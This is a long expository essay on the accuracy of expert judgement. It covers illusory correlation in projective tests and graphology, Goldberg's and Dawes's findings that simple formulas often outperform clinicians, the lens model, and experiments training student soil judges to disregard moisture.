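Almost all the evidence on investigators' accuracy today comes from people looking at burn marks in small test rooms or photographs. They correctly identify the part of the room where the fire started about 84% of the time if the fire went out half a minute after flashover, and roughly 70% of the time after a minute. After two or three minutes they do no better than chance and may do much worse. They also do about as well as chance when judging whether a floor once had liquid on it. There is no comparable figure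 for complete investigations, which include witnesses, laboratory tests and time to sift the debris. Calculating one would require a large set of real fires whose causes were known independently, which is hard to assemble because such fires rarely need an investigator.

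## Psychologists who saw symptoms in drawings and inkblots

Fire investigators learned many of their false rules from teachers and books, so it is hard to tell how far their own cases misled them. In the 1960s the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman found a way to study the effect of cases alone. They collected rules that clinical psychologists used to interpret two popular tests, then gave students who did not know the rules a set of cases arranged so that the rules did not hold. The students still reported the same rules.

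### What the tests were supposed to reveal

In the Draw-a-Person test, which Karen Machover published in 1949, a psychologist asks the patient to draw a person, then usually another of the opposite sex. In the Rorschach test, the patient looks at ten symmetrical inkblots and says what each one looks like. *The Legacy of Hermann Rorschach and His Inkblots* describes how Rorschach, a Swiss psychiatrist, made the blots by dripping ink onto paper and folding it. He mainly scored the form of the answers, such as whether the patient had used the whole blot or a small detail, and whether anything in it seemed to move. Later clinicians also drew conclusions from what the patient saw.

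Both tests are projective, meaning that patients supposedly reveal something about themselves when they interpret an ambiguous picture or draw on a blank page. *The Scientific Status of Projective Techniques* (Lilienfeld, Wood and Garb, 2000) accepts a mild version of this idea, since personality and experience do influence how people interpret ambiguous things. Inferring one trait from one detail is much harder, because a man who draws staring eyes may be suspicious or may just be bad at drawing eyes.

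Clinicians used the results when deciding whether to commit a patient to hospital or judging whether someone might commit suicide. *Test results are what you think they are* (Chapman and Chapman, 1982) cites a survey that found these were the two most widely used psychological tests of any kind. Research had not supported the Draw-a-Person signs. *Clinical psychologists' ability to use the Draw-A-Person test* (Schaeffer, 1964) noted that studies of specific signs had "typically been negative".

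### Signs that students found for themselves

The Chapmans began their first study, from 1967, by asking clinical psychologists which features of a drawing went with particular symptoms and traits (Watts, Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015, *Illusory Correlation*). The clinicians largely agreed with one another, with 91% saying that odd eyes were a sign of suspiciousness and 82% linking a large or emphasised head to intelligence (or, in some descriptions of the study, to worry about one's intelligence). The test's manuals made the same claims, although many studies had already contradicted them.

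The Chapmans then showed drawings to undergraduates. Each drawing came with two statements about the man who had supposedly made it, such as that he was suspicious of other people or worried about how manly he was. The statements covered the six symptoms from the survey, and the Chapmans assigned them at random, so the "suspicious" men were no more likely than the others to have drawn odd eyes. Afterwards they asked the students which features had gone with which symptoms. Like the clinicians, the students said that suspicious men tended to draw odd eyes and that men worried about their manliness tended to draw broad shoulders.

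The students had no experience of the test and had seen no evidence for these links, so they must have believed in them beforehand. The Chapmans traced these beliefs to associations between words and ideas. People watch with their eyes and think with their heads, so eyes suggest suspicion and a head suggests intelligence. The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out that paranoid people are often wide-eyed, which makes the link between eyes and suspicion even more plausible, although it doesn't follow that they draw other people that way.

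The illusion was just as strong when students had more time with the drawings. In the first experiment, the students saw each drawing for 30 seconds. In later ones, students went through the drawings once a day for three days, or looked at each for as long as they liked.

In 1969 the Chapmans published a similar study of the Rorschach and supposed signs of homosexuality, which the American Psychiatric Association then classed as a disorder. The great majority of clinicians said homosexual patients tended to see things like genitals, an anus, women's clothing or figures of uncertain sex in the blots. The Chapmans again gave students answers and personality statements with no statistical relation between them, and the students reported the same signs as the clinicians.

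Earlier research had given some support to other signs, such as seeing a monster in one of the blots. Few people would associate monsters with homosexuality, and clinicians rarely named these signs. The Chapmans' title called illusory correlation "an obstacle to the use of valid psychodiagnostic signs". A clinician who already has a sign that feels obvious and seems to work has little reason to look for a less obvious one.

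### Counting all four kinds of case

Suppose a clinician has tested 100 patients, 40 of them suspicious, and has sorted their drawings by whether the eyes look odd.

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd eyes | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| Ordinary eyes | 16 | 24 | 40 |

Suspicious patients make up 40% of those who drew odd eyes (24 out of 60) and 40% of those who drew ordinary eyes (16 out of 40). The eyes therefore don't help her predict who is suspicious, just as a firm handshake didn't help the lender predict repayment. But she may notice that most of her suspicious patients (24 out of 40) drew odd eyes. That may seem to prove a connection, but most of the other patients (36 out of 60) drew odd eyes too.

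As Watts and colleagues note, people tend to remember the top left cell best. Suppose the clinician remembers all 24 patients in it but only half of those in each of the others. Her remembered table is then:

| | Suspicious | Not suspicious | Share suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd eyes | 24 | 18 | 57% |
| Ordinary eyes | 8 | 12 | 40% |

She now remembers a link that her patients never showed. If she tests 1,000 patients and forgets them in the same proportions, the percentages will still be 57 and 40. Ruscio (2006), in a chapter on clinical judgement, points out that limits on memory and attention affect everyone's judgement, not only clinicians'.

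Even with a perfect memory, she could still go wrong, because she has to decide which eyes are odd. If she knows which patients are suspicious before she looks, she may call six of their drawings odd that she would otherwise have called ordinary. She would then count 30 suspicious patients among the 66 who drew odd eyes (45%), and 10 among the 34 who drew ordinary ones (29%). A written tally would contain the same mistake unless someone who knew nothing about the patients had sorted the drawings.

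### Large handwriting and large egos

The Chapmans' method had two weaknesses. They asked students to name signs, which hinted that signs existed, and they did not measure how strong the links seemed. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, addressed both in a study of graphology, the practice of judging personality from handwriting. Employers, particularly in France, have used graphology to choose staff. A review of more than 200 studies found that its correlation with personality was about 0.12 at best (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), which is too weak for anyone to notice by eye.

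King and Koehler gave 78 students a casebook with 40 handwriting samples, all copies of the same cooking recipe. Opposite each sample was a made-up personality profile, assigned at random. The researchers warned the students that some or all of the handwriting features might predict nothing. The students studied the casebook for 15 minutes, then rated 84 possible links between handwriting features and traits. The researchers had taken six pairings from graphology books, such as large writing with egotism and rising lines with optimism. In all six, the students' average ratings went in the direction the graphologists claimed.

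Eighty other students, who did not know that the study involved handwriting, rated the similarity in meaning of pairs of words such as "fast" and "impulsive". Their ratings accounted for 47% of the variation in the links that the first group saw.

The students' error was not overfitting, because they learned hardly anything from the cases. Random pairing always leaves some accidental correlations, which the students could have picked up, like the lender who came to trust blue ink. But half of the students had a version of the casebook in which every personality score was reversed, so an accidental correlation in one version ran the opposite way in the other. If the students had been overfitting, the two groups would have tended to disagree. Instead, their average ratings were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83, and the accidental correlations explained almost none of the variation.

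King and Koehler also tested whether the students had seen no links at all and had guessed in order to give the researchers something. They gave 58 new students casebooks that contained some almost perfect links, with correlations of 0.95 or more, so that anyone who wanted something to report had real links to report. Half of these links agreed with graphology and half contradicted it. Most of the students' average ratings went in the right direction, but the students saw a link as much weaker when it went against the meaning of the words. When the casebook linked large writing to egotism, they rated the link at 2.03 on a scale that ran up to 4. When it linked large writing equally strongly to modesty, they rated that link at only 0.45.

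In one casebook, nearly all the fast writers were cautious, but students still reported that fast writers were impulsive. "Fast" and "impulsive" were among the closest in meaning of all the pairs. Speed was also one of the hardest features to judge from a finished page, so students had more room to see what they expected, like the clinician deciding which eyes are odd.

### Training and practice

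A course in the test does not seem to remove the illusion. In 1976 Dowling and Graham studied the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long questionnaire. They paired the names of its scales, such as "Depression", with statements about behaviour, such as "keeps his clothes neat", and made sure that no statement appeared more often with one scale than with another. Watts and colleagues report that undergraduates saw false links for six of the ten statements, and that graduate students who had taken a course on the MMPI saw them for nine. With only ten statements, this is weak evidence that training makes the illusion worse, but it is a reason to doubt that training removes it.

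One course is very different from twenty years of practice, and the undergraduates in these studies had only paper patients and nothing at stake. It is also reasonable to expect fast writers to be impulsive, because things that sound alike often do go together, and a few dozen cases may not be enough to overturn that expectation. This defence is stronger for the Chapmans' students than for King and Koehler's, who had been told to judge only by the casebook and ignored cases that nearly all supported the same conclusion. It is weakest for the clinicians, who had seen many patients and could have read the negative studies.

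In some ways a clinic is a harder place to learn than a laboratory. The students were given a definite statement about each man and could have kept a tally, but a clinician has to judge for herself whether a patient is suspicious. The drawing may influence her judgement, even if the feedback she gets is not selective. King and Koehler describe how a graphologist could become more confident without learning anything about the writers. If he thinks that a regular rhythm shows reliability and that carefully dotted i's show conscientiousness, he will expect to find both in the same handwriting. He may then overestimate how often they occur together and conclude that the two signs confirm each other.

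In *Seek and Ye Shall Find* (1996), Ben-Shakhar, Bar-Hillel and colleagues gave expert clinicians sets of test results that included the Rorschach and the Draw-a-Person. They suggested that the patient had borderline personality disorder for half of the sets, and paranoid personality disorder for the other half. The experts tended to see the suggested disorder. This is a mistake about a single patient, but if clinicians see every new case as confirmation, they can go on believing a false rule however many patients they assess. In *School psychologists' diagnoses of learning disabilities* (1995), certified school psychologists read case files that mixed relevant and irrelevant information, and tended to base their diagnoses on false beliefs about what mattered.

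The students showed that a person can arrive at these rules without a manual, but the clinicians of the 1960s had manuals, so the experiments can't settle where the clinicians got their rules. Probably both the manuals and their own impressions played a part. A manual's claim about eyes would have sounded right to anyone who read it, and patients would then have seemed to confirm it. Either way, long practice was not evidence that the signs worked. This matters in court because mental health experts commonly defend their conclusions there by citing years of experience, as Dawes (1989) observed in *Experience and validity of clinical judgment*.

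### Which scores hold up

The Chapmans tested only particular signs, so the tests as a whole might still have been useful. Lilienfeld and colleagues reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded that a few Rorschach scores had support but the large majority did not. The evidence for drawings of people was weaker still. Some measures taken from drawings may reflect artistic ability or intelligence, but they reveal little or nothing about mental illness. In a 1995 survey, about 25 years after the Chapmans published their results, 82% of clinical psychologists said they used the Rorschach at least occasionally.

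A score that differs between patients and other people may still be useless in a clinic. Researchers often compare two groups of equal size, and Lilienfeld and colleagues warn that this makes a test look better than it is when the condition is rare. Suppose that 60% of abused children and 30% of other children show a certain sign. In a study with 100 of each, 60 of the 90 children with the sign, or two in three, have been abused. But if only 50 children in 1,000 have been abused, 30 of them will show the sign, and so will 285 others. A psychologist who treats the sign as proof of abuse will then be wrong about nine times out of ten.

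Healthy people can also get alarming Rorschach scores. *What's Wrong with This Picture?*, a plain-language review by the same critics in Scientific American, describes a study of blood bank volunteers in which one in six had scores that supposedly indicated schizophrenia.

Defenders of the Rorschach point to its average performance. *Rorschach Evaluation of Personality and Emotional Characteristics in Adolescents With Migraine* cites an average correlation of 0.32 between Rorschach scores and what they were supposed to measure, across 523 comparisons. The MMPI's average was the same, so it is hard to dismiss the Rorschach while trusting the MMPI. But a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people, and an average can combine a few good scores with many worthless ones.

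The most persuasive evidence for the Rorschach is that one of its critics, Howard Garb, partly changed his mind. He had called for a moratorium on using the test in clinics and courts. After a large review of the evidence by Joni Mihura and colleagues, he and other critics withdrew that advice for a few scores, which they called the "Cognitive Quartet", but not for the rest of the test. *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion* quotes them as convinced that these scores give valid information about cognitive ability, which is very different from revealing hidden desires through what a patient sees.

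Machover's manual gave false signs a wider audience, but putting signs in writing also allowed researchers to test them. Standard scoring eventually let researchers separate the few useful scores from the others.

### Reducing the illusion

Nobody has found a reliable way to prevent illusory correlation. Telling people about a bias and asking them to avoid it has mostly failed for other biases, such as the feeling after an event that one knew it all along. Watts and colleagues knew of no equivalent study for illusory correlation, though the warning in King and Koehler's experiment did not prevent it. Another proposal is to teach people to consider how common each event is, which would require them to use all four cells of the table, but no one had tested this when Watts and colleagues wrote. They cite one encouraging result from a 2011 paper by Matute, Yarritu and Vadillo, which found that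 people made fewer such errors once they understood the conditions that lead to them.

It may be easier to change how people receive the information. Eder, Fiedler and Hamm-Eder (2011) cite a review of many experiments on a related illusion, in which people wrongly associate good or bad behaviour with a group. The illusion was stronger when people had more to remember and weaker when they saw the numbers in a table. A clinician who kept a table of her cases would not have to rely on memory, but her judgement of which drawings have odd eyes would still need checking.

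Garb, Wood and colleagues recommend that psychologists learn which individual scores research has supported and avoid the rest. This advice does not remove the illusion, so a psychologist who follows it may still feel that staring eyes look suspicious, but will leave that out of the report.

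## Diagnosticians outdone by formulas of their own judgement

Clinicians who took odd eyes as a sign of suspicion were using a cue that predicted nothing. Clinicians can also have useful information but combine it poorly. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported on 29 clinicians' diagnoses of patients from the MMPI, a long questionnaire. He built a simple formula to imitate each clinician's judgements, and most of the formulas were slightly more accurate than the clinicians themselves.

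### Clinical and statistical prediction

Goldberg was joining a dispute that Paul Meehl had opened in 1954 with a book comparing two ways of predicting what people will do. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, someone puts a few facts into a formula, usually one based on how earlier cases turned out. According to the long extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better.

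One of these studies followed 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades from two numbers, their school rank and their aptitude test score. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, predicted the grades no more accurately than the clerk, although they had the same two numbers plus further test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student.

Meehl was cautious about his tally because almost all the studies concerned predictions of success in training, a return to crime or recovery from psychosis, and some gave little information about the clinicians' skill. In a 1996 preface, he cited a much larger review of 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinicians.

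A formula of this kind requires records of outcomes, which many professionals don't have. A psychologist who answers calls at a suicide prevention centre only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. In *Man versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether anything could improve such a person's judgement without data on outcomes.

### Twenty-nine clinicians and their imitations

Goldberg used data Meehl had collected on 861 patients from seven hospitals and clinics, about half of them diagnosed as psychotic and the rest as neurotic. The 29 clinicians saw only each patient's scores on 11 MMPI scales and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic.

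Goldberg used linear regression to recover a clinician's judgement policy. This method multiplies each patient's scores on the 11 MMPI scales by a set of weights, one per scale, and adds up the results. The best weights are those that minimise the sum of the squared differences between these totals and the clinician's ratings over all the patients. If a clinician tends to rate patients one step higher for every ten extra points on some scale, other scores being equal, that scale gets a weight of about 0.1. The calculation does not use the patients' real diagnoses.

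Such a formula has the advantage of being more consistent than the clinician. Suppose she rates a profile 7 on Monday and an identical one 5 on Friday, when she is tired. The formula gives both patients the same rating, probably near 6. Her moods, lapses of attention and memories of the previous patient don't vary with the MMPI scores, so the regression averages out most of their influence.

When Goldberg compared the ratings with the hospitals' diagnoses, 25 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. The improvement was small, with an average correlation with the diagnosis of 0.28 for the clinicians and 0.31 for their formulas. The best clinician reached 0.39. A rule that Goldberg had earlier derived from real diagnoses, which added three of the scales and subtracted two others, reached 0.44.

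The formulas also held up on new cases. When Goldberg built them from half the patients and tested them on the other half, they beat the clinicians in 86% of comparisons. When he built them from only a tenth, they still beat the clinicians in 72%. But a formula can overfit too. Among 200 patients from one setting, every formula beat its clinician when Goldberg built it from all the cases. When he built formulas from about 33 of these patients and tested them on the rest, only 62% beat their clinicians. With 11 weights to estimate from 33 ratings, the regression had begun to fit accidents in the clinician's ratings.

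Goldberg marked only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", presumably because the hospital staff in the others might have seen the MMPI before making the diagnosis. The formulas did better than the average clinician in two of these three. In the third and largest, with 181 patients, the clinicians clearly did better, with an average correlation of 0.20 against 0.13 for the formulas. The formulas' 25 wins out of 29 are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, which makes later researchers' repetitions of the comparison on other tasks important.

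Averaging the ratings of all 29 clinicians worked better than using a formula that imitated a typical clinician. The average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a formula fitted to it did slightly worse, at 0.33. One clinician's inconsistency has little effect on an average of 29, so the formula had hardly any left to remove. But few clinics can afford to have 29 people rate every patient.

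### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik pictured judgement as a lens. The outcome is on one side, the judgement is on the other, and the cues are in between. Researchers in the 1960s turned this picture into an equation that separates several reasons why a judge may be wrong:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

All its terms are correlations:

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes.
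- Re is the predictability of the outcome, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear formula for predicting them from the cues. It measures environment validity, as far as a weighted sum can capture it.
- Rs is the judge's consistency, the correlation between the judgements and the linear formula fitted to them.
- G is the match between the judge's policy and reality, the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas.
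- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge makes good use of something that the formulas miss, such as a pattern among the cues or a fact that nobody recorded.

The two square roots give the unexplained part of the outcomes and of the judgements, so C matters most when both formulas fit badly.

Suppose that Re is 0.6, Rs is 0.7 and C is zero. The second half of the equation is then zero, so the judge's accuracy is G × 0.6 × 0.7. A formula that models the judge applies the same policy with perfect consistency, so its accuracy is G × 0.6.

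| Match with reality (G) | Judge | Formula of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Using a spurious cue can lower a judge's G. Imagine two unrelated cues, measured on the same scale, of which only one predicts the outcome. A judge who gives the useless cue three quarters of the weight of the good one has a G of 0.8. A judge who gives it about 1.7 times the weight of the good one has a G of 0.5. Replacing the second judge with a formula raises accuracy from 0.21 to 0.30, but the formula keeps the same relative weights. It is still less accurate than the first judge, who is inconsistent but has a better policy.

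Replacing either judge with a formula gives the same proportional improvement, about 43%, so the size of the improvement does not show whether the policy is any good. Finding G requires knowing how the cases turned out.

Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's 1965 warning that if judges share misconceptions about some piece of information, a simulation of them will weight it badly too. Averaging many judges does not remove a mistake they share. A formula modelled on the clinicians who almost unanimously took odd eyes as a sign of suspiciousness would have given odd eyes a substantial positive weight, and so would a formula modelled on their average opinion.

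However, a formula can only use cues that someone recorded. If a clinician is swayed by how a patient dresses, but dress is neither in the data nor related to anything in the data, the formula leaves out its influence, along with that of her moods. Useful cues that nobody recorded are lost in the same way.

In Goldberg's study the average clinician had a G of 0.68, an Rs of 0.77 and a C of 0.08, and Re was 0.46. Replacing this clinician with a formula would have raised accuracy by about 0.07 through perfect consistency, but lowered it by about 0.05 by leaving out whatever the clinician knew that a weighted sum could not express. The small net gain is why the formulas were so often more accurate than the clinicians, but only slightly.

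### Equal weights

Goldberg's result seemed to mean that clinicians had sound policies but applied them inconsistently. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a test of this interpretation. For each of five prediction tasks, Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had replaced the judges' weights with random ones 10,000 times, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a higher aptitude score, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour. They also tried giving every cue the same weight.

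These are the correlations with the true outcome:

| Task | Judges | Formulas of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
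| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Value of ellipses, set by experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Random weights did about as well on average as the weights inferred from the judges, and equal weights did better in every task. The judges' formulas had outperformed the judges mainly because any rule does fairly well if it is applied consistently and counts each cue in the right direction. The comparisons gave no evidence of special skill in how the judges weighted one cue against another.

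Weighted sums of the same cues tend to be very similar. If X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale, the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80, even though their weights are swapped. Getting the direction of a cue wrong is much more serious, since the correlation between X + Y and X − Y is zero.

Equal weights also can't overfit, because nobody estimates them from past cases. In the Illinois task, which had ten cues and only 90 students, weights fitted to actual grades reached 0.69 on the students used to fit them but only 0.57 on others, slightly below equal weights. With 861 patients and 11 cues, fitted weights were almost as accurate on new cases and easily beat equal ones. Dawes advises against fitting weights to outcomes unless there are at least 15 or 20 cases for each cue.

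The comparison with the faculty ratings is probably unfair to the admissions committee. The figure of 0.19 comes from only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted, so it can't show whether the committee was good at spotting hopeless applicants. Selective feedback therefore affects the researcher as well as the committee.

Equal weighting needs someone who knows which cues matter and in which direction. Dawes thinks experts are good at this but bad at adding the cues up. However, a spurious cue that the experts believe in then counts as much as a valid one. With five equally good cues and five worthless ones, all unrelated to one another, adding all ten with equal weights is only 71% as accurate as adding the good five.

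### Five decades of lens model studies

Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007) combined results from 78 papers, covering 259 judgement tasks and almost 320,000 judgements. The published version (2008), which has the same title, covers a slightly different set of 249 tasks. In the 2007 version, average accuracy was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for the formulas fitted to them, and the formulas were more accurate on average in every grouping of tasks they tried. Average predictability was 0.79, consistency 0.80, match with reality 0.81 and C only 0.05.

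These averages overstate the accuracy of human judgement, because 208 of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues and feedback after each judgement. Average accuracy was 0.44 where people had no chance to learn during the study.

After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts applied their policies more consistently than novices, but that their policies matched reality no better. This suggests that practice doesn't necessarily correct a bad policy. Years of practice with a spurious cue could produce this pattern in some experts, though the averages can't show whether that happened.

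A formula also has less to improve when the judge is more consistent. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked only at realistic tasks and left out studies that gave the judges feedback. The formula beat the judge in 42 of 52 tasks. On average, it added 0.12 to accuracy when the judges were novices but only 0.03 when they were experts, a gain that could easily be zero. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the formula and the judge did equally well.

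How a researcher prepares the cues can also determine whether experts or the formulas modelling their judgement are more accurate. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 bank loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the time and their formulas 72%, apparently a rare exception to the formulas' advantage. Goldberg noticed that some ratios had a few extreme values. After he rescaled those ratios, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they modelled. Dawes added that a single ratio, assets to liabilities, classified 80% of the firms correctly.

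### Whether experts can state their own policy

Regression is needed to find out which cues experts use because experts may not be able to report their own weights accurately. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published an influential argument that people often can't identify what influenced their judgements. In one of their demonstrations, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and strongly preferred the rightmost pair. No one gave its position as a reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about position denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a choice using a plausible theory of what would influence it, without direct access to what did. Kahneman and Klein cite the paper as a reason not to expect accurate explanations from decision makers.

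Choosing stockings is unlike professional work, where the cues are familiar and the judge has thought about them for years. A closer test is to ask professionals how much weight they give each cue and compare their answers with the weights inferred from their decisions. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1972 study of stockbrokers by Paul Slovic and two colleagues. The brokers' stated weights often differed from the inferred ones, and brokers with longer careers tended to describe how they weighed the cues less accurately. In such studies, people commonly overstate their use of minor cues and rely on a few major ones more than they realise. The fire investigators who never named the greatest damage as their main guide, but rated it highly when asked about it, may also have relied on it more than they realised.

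Defenders of self-insight reply that these comparisons treat the inferred weights as the judge's true weights. As Einhorn and Hogarth pointed out, a formula can predict a judge's decisions well and still get individual weights wrong. Researchers call such a formula "paramorphic", meaning that it reproduces the judgements without necessarily reproducing the thinking behind them. Goldberg himself thought it somewhat inappropriate to use the formulas to explain how clinicians think.

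Another reply is that dividing 100 points among ten cues is an unnatural way to describe one's thinking. Around 1990 Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty showed students sets of weights inferred from several people's decisions and asked them to pick out their own. Many could, even though people are usually poor at stating such weights, which suggests that they knew more about their policies than they could put into numbers. The result is weaker evidence that people know when spurious cues influence them, because someone can recognise their overall policy without knowing that a particular cue influences it.

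Stated weights are therefore a poor check for spurious cues, and inferred weights are better but not infallible. Interviews about particular incidents can reveal further cues, as they did with nurses of newborn babies. Knowing their own weights may not help people much. Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people which weights they were using made them more accurate, though telling them how the cues were actually related to the outcome did help.

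### What a formula might miss

The oldest objection to formulas is that experts see patterns and don't just add up scores. A high score on one scale may mean one thing when another scale is low and something else when that scale is high. Psychologists call reading scores this way configural judgement. Meehl chose the task of telling psychosis from neurosis because MMPI users believed it depended on this kind of judgement. The clinicians did have a little skill at it. They saw only the 11 scores, so their positive C must have come mostly from using the scores in ways that a weighted sum could not express. But this skill added less to their accuracy than their inconsistency took away.

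Even a configural outcome may not favour the expert. In the ellipse task, the experimenters set each value by multiplying pairs of features and adding the products, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. An equally weighted sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with the values, against 0.84 for the judges, because more of any feature always raised the value. A simple sum would fail if a feature raised the value in some cases and lowered it in others. Experts' work seems to involve more of what simple formulas miss, since average C was 0.17 in the tasks that Karelaia and Hogarth classed as involving experts and 0.03 in those with novices.

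Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection. A formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight because he goes almost every week, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. No formula can include every rare fact of this kind.

In practice, experts tend to find too many "broken legs", the rare facts that make a formula's prediction wrong. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions. In ten cases such a fact makes it wrong, and in the other 990 it is right 80% of the time. An expert reverses its prediction in all ten special cases, but also in 50 ordinary ones that she mistakes for special. The formula was right in 40 of those 50, so her reversals correct 20 predictions in total and spoil 40, leaving her with 20 fewer correct predictions than the formula alone.

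One of the studies in Meehl's book tested something close to this. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new students after interviewing each for about an hour. Pollock quotes Meehl's report that counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended to do worse than the formula, though the difference was only borderline significant. The weaker counsellors nevertheless improved when they were allowed to use the formula, even though their changes did not make its predictions more accurate. These averages can't rule out that a few of the changes were justified. They are also limited evidence about settings where decisive facts are common or missing one would have very serious consequences.

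Such exceptions are memorable, which may be why institutions abandon formulas that work. According to Dawes, a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's rule for the MMPI because it made obvious errors. Neither Dawes nor Goldberg knew of any clinician who had done better with the same scores.

The strongest objection is that only a person can perceive some cues. A formula can't use the texture of a tissue sample or the tone of an interview until someone has observed and rated it. The research largely supports this objection. In tasks with more than three cues, Karelaia and Hogarth found an average accuracy of 0.62 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, and 0.46 when researchers gave them the values. Replacing judges with formulas also helped less when the judges had found the cues themselves.

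But perceiving a cue and knowing what it implies are separate skills. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. They rated nine features of each biopsy, then the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the feature ratings did predict survival once Einhorn combined them in a formula fitted to the survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that formulas imitating the pathologists' overall ratings predicted survival very slightly worse than the pathologists did.

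## Soil judges who learned to ignore irrelevant properties

Einhorn's pathologists described biopsies usefully but drew poor conclusions from them. Soil judges can make mistakes earlier, while examining a sample, because an irrelevant property can change how the soil feels in their hands. Gaeth and Shanteau (1984), in *Reducing the influence of irrelevant information on experienced decision makers*, tried to train twelve student judges out of this error and found that practice helped but a lecture hardly did.

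### What soil judges estimate by hand

In an annual American competition, college students describe and classify soils from what they observe, the surrounding landscape and some laboratory data (NRCS, *Region IV Collegiate Soils Judging*, 2024). The national contest in March 2026 had a record 338 participants (Ricker, *Results from the 2026 National Soil Judging Contest*, 2026).

One basic skill is estimating a soil's texture, its proportions of sand, silt and clay. These terms refer only to particle size. Sand grains are up to 2 millimetres across, clay particles are smaller than 0.002 millimetres, and silt lies in between. Texture largely determines how fast water drains through a soil and how much stays in it.

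Purdue University's *Soil and Landscape Properties*, a manual for soil judges, explains how to judge soil texture by hand. The judge takes a heaping tablespoon of soil and adds water until it handles like modelling clay. She squeezes it to see whether it holds together, then rubs it between thumb and forefinger to push out a ribbon. Sandy soil feels grainy and forms no ribbon, while clayey soil is sticky and forms a long, thin one.

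A laboratory can measure a soil's proportions of sand, silt and clay by sieving it and timing how fast the particles settle in water. Soil judges can therefore check their estimates against an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which fire investigators and users of inkblots mostly couldn't do. The soil scientists Franzmeier and Owens graded students by how far their estimates fell from the laboratory's figures. In *Estimate soil texture-by-feel* (2008), Owens says the scores can also show people whether their estimates are consistently too high or too low, "which helps them calibrate their fingers".

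Water, gravel and roots are not part of a soil's texture. *Soil Texture*, an Australian field guide, says to remove gravel, roots and other organic material before starting, and warns that moisture affects the length of the ribbon. Since a long ribbon is a sign of clay, a sample that is too wet or too dry can mislead the judge.

Even professionals are often slightly wrong about soil texture. *A Comparison of Soil Texture-by-Feel Estimates* (Salley et al., 2018) compared some 240,000 field estimates by trained soil scientists with laboratory results. The scientists named the right one of twelve texture classes 66% of the time, and the right one or an adjacent one 91% of the time. Seasonal technicians with little training named the right class only 27% to 41% of the time. Laboratory measurements are also off by several percentage points, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%. In another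 large database, Richer-de-Forges and colleagues found 73% agreement and traced most of the disagreements to very fine and coarse sand. Very fine sand presumably feels smoother than judges expect.

### A lecture, then practice

Durbin (1991), in *Reducing the Effect of Irrelevant Information with Cognitive Feedback*, names moisture as the irrelevant property in Gaeth and Shanteau's experiment. A pretest showed that irrelevant information was influencing the twelve judges' estimates. A lecture modelled on ordinary classroom teaching then reduced the influence only minimally. After interactive training modelled on a laboratory class, the influence fell significantly and the estimates became more accurate. Gaeth and Shanteau retested five of the judges more than a year later, and the training still seemed to be working.

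Lebsack (2001), in *The effects of expertise and information relevance on information search strategy*, reports that the student judges estimated the percentages of sand, silt and clay in 16 samples before and after the interactive training. At the follow-up, they were about as accurate as an expert. Gaeth and Shanteau call the students experienced, while Lebsack calls them novices, so the result probably applies best to people who have some practice but are not professionals.

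Reducing the influence of moisture doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate, so Durbin thinks it important that the experiment measured the two separately. Suppose a judge handles two samples that are both 25% clay, one wetter than the other. Before training, she estimates 24% and 34%. Afterwards, she estimates 32% for both. Moisture no longer affects her estimates, but her average error has grown from 5 percentage points to 7. Gaeth and Shanteau's judges became both less influenced by moisture and more accurate.

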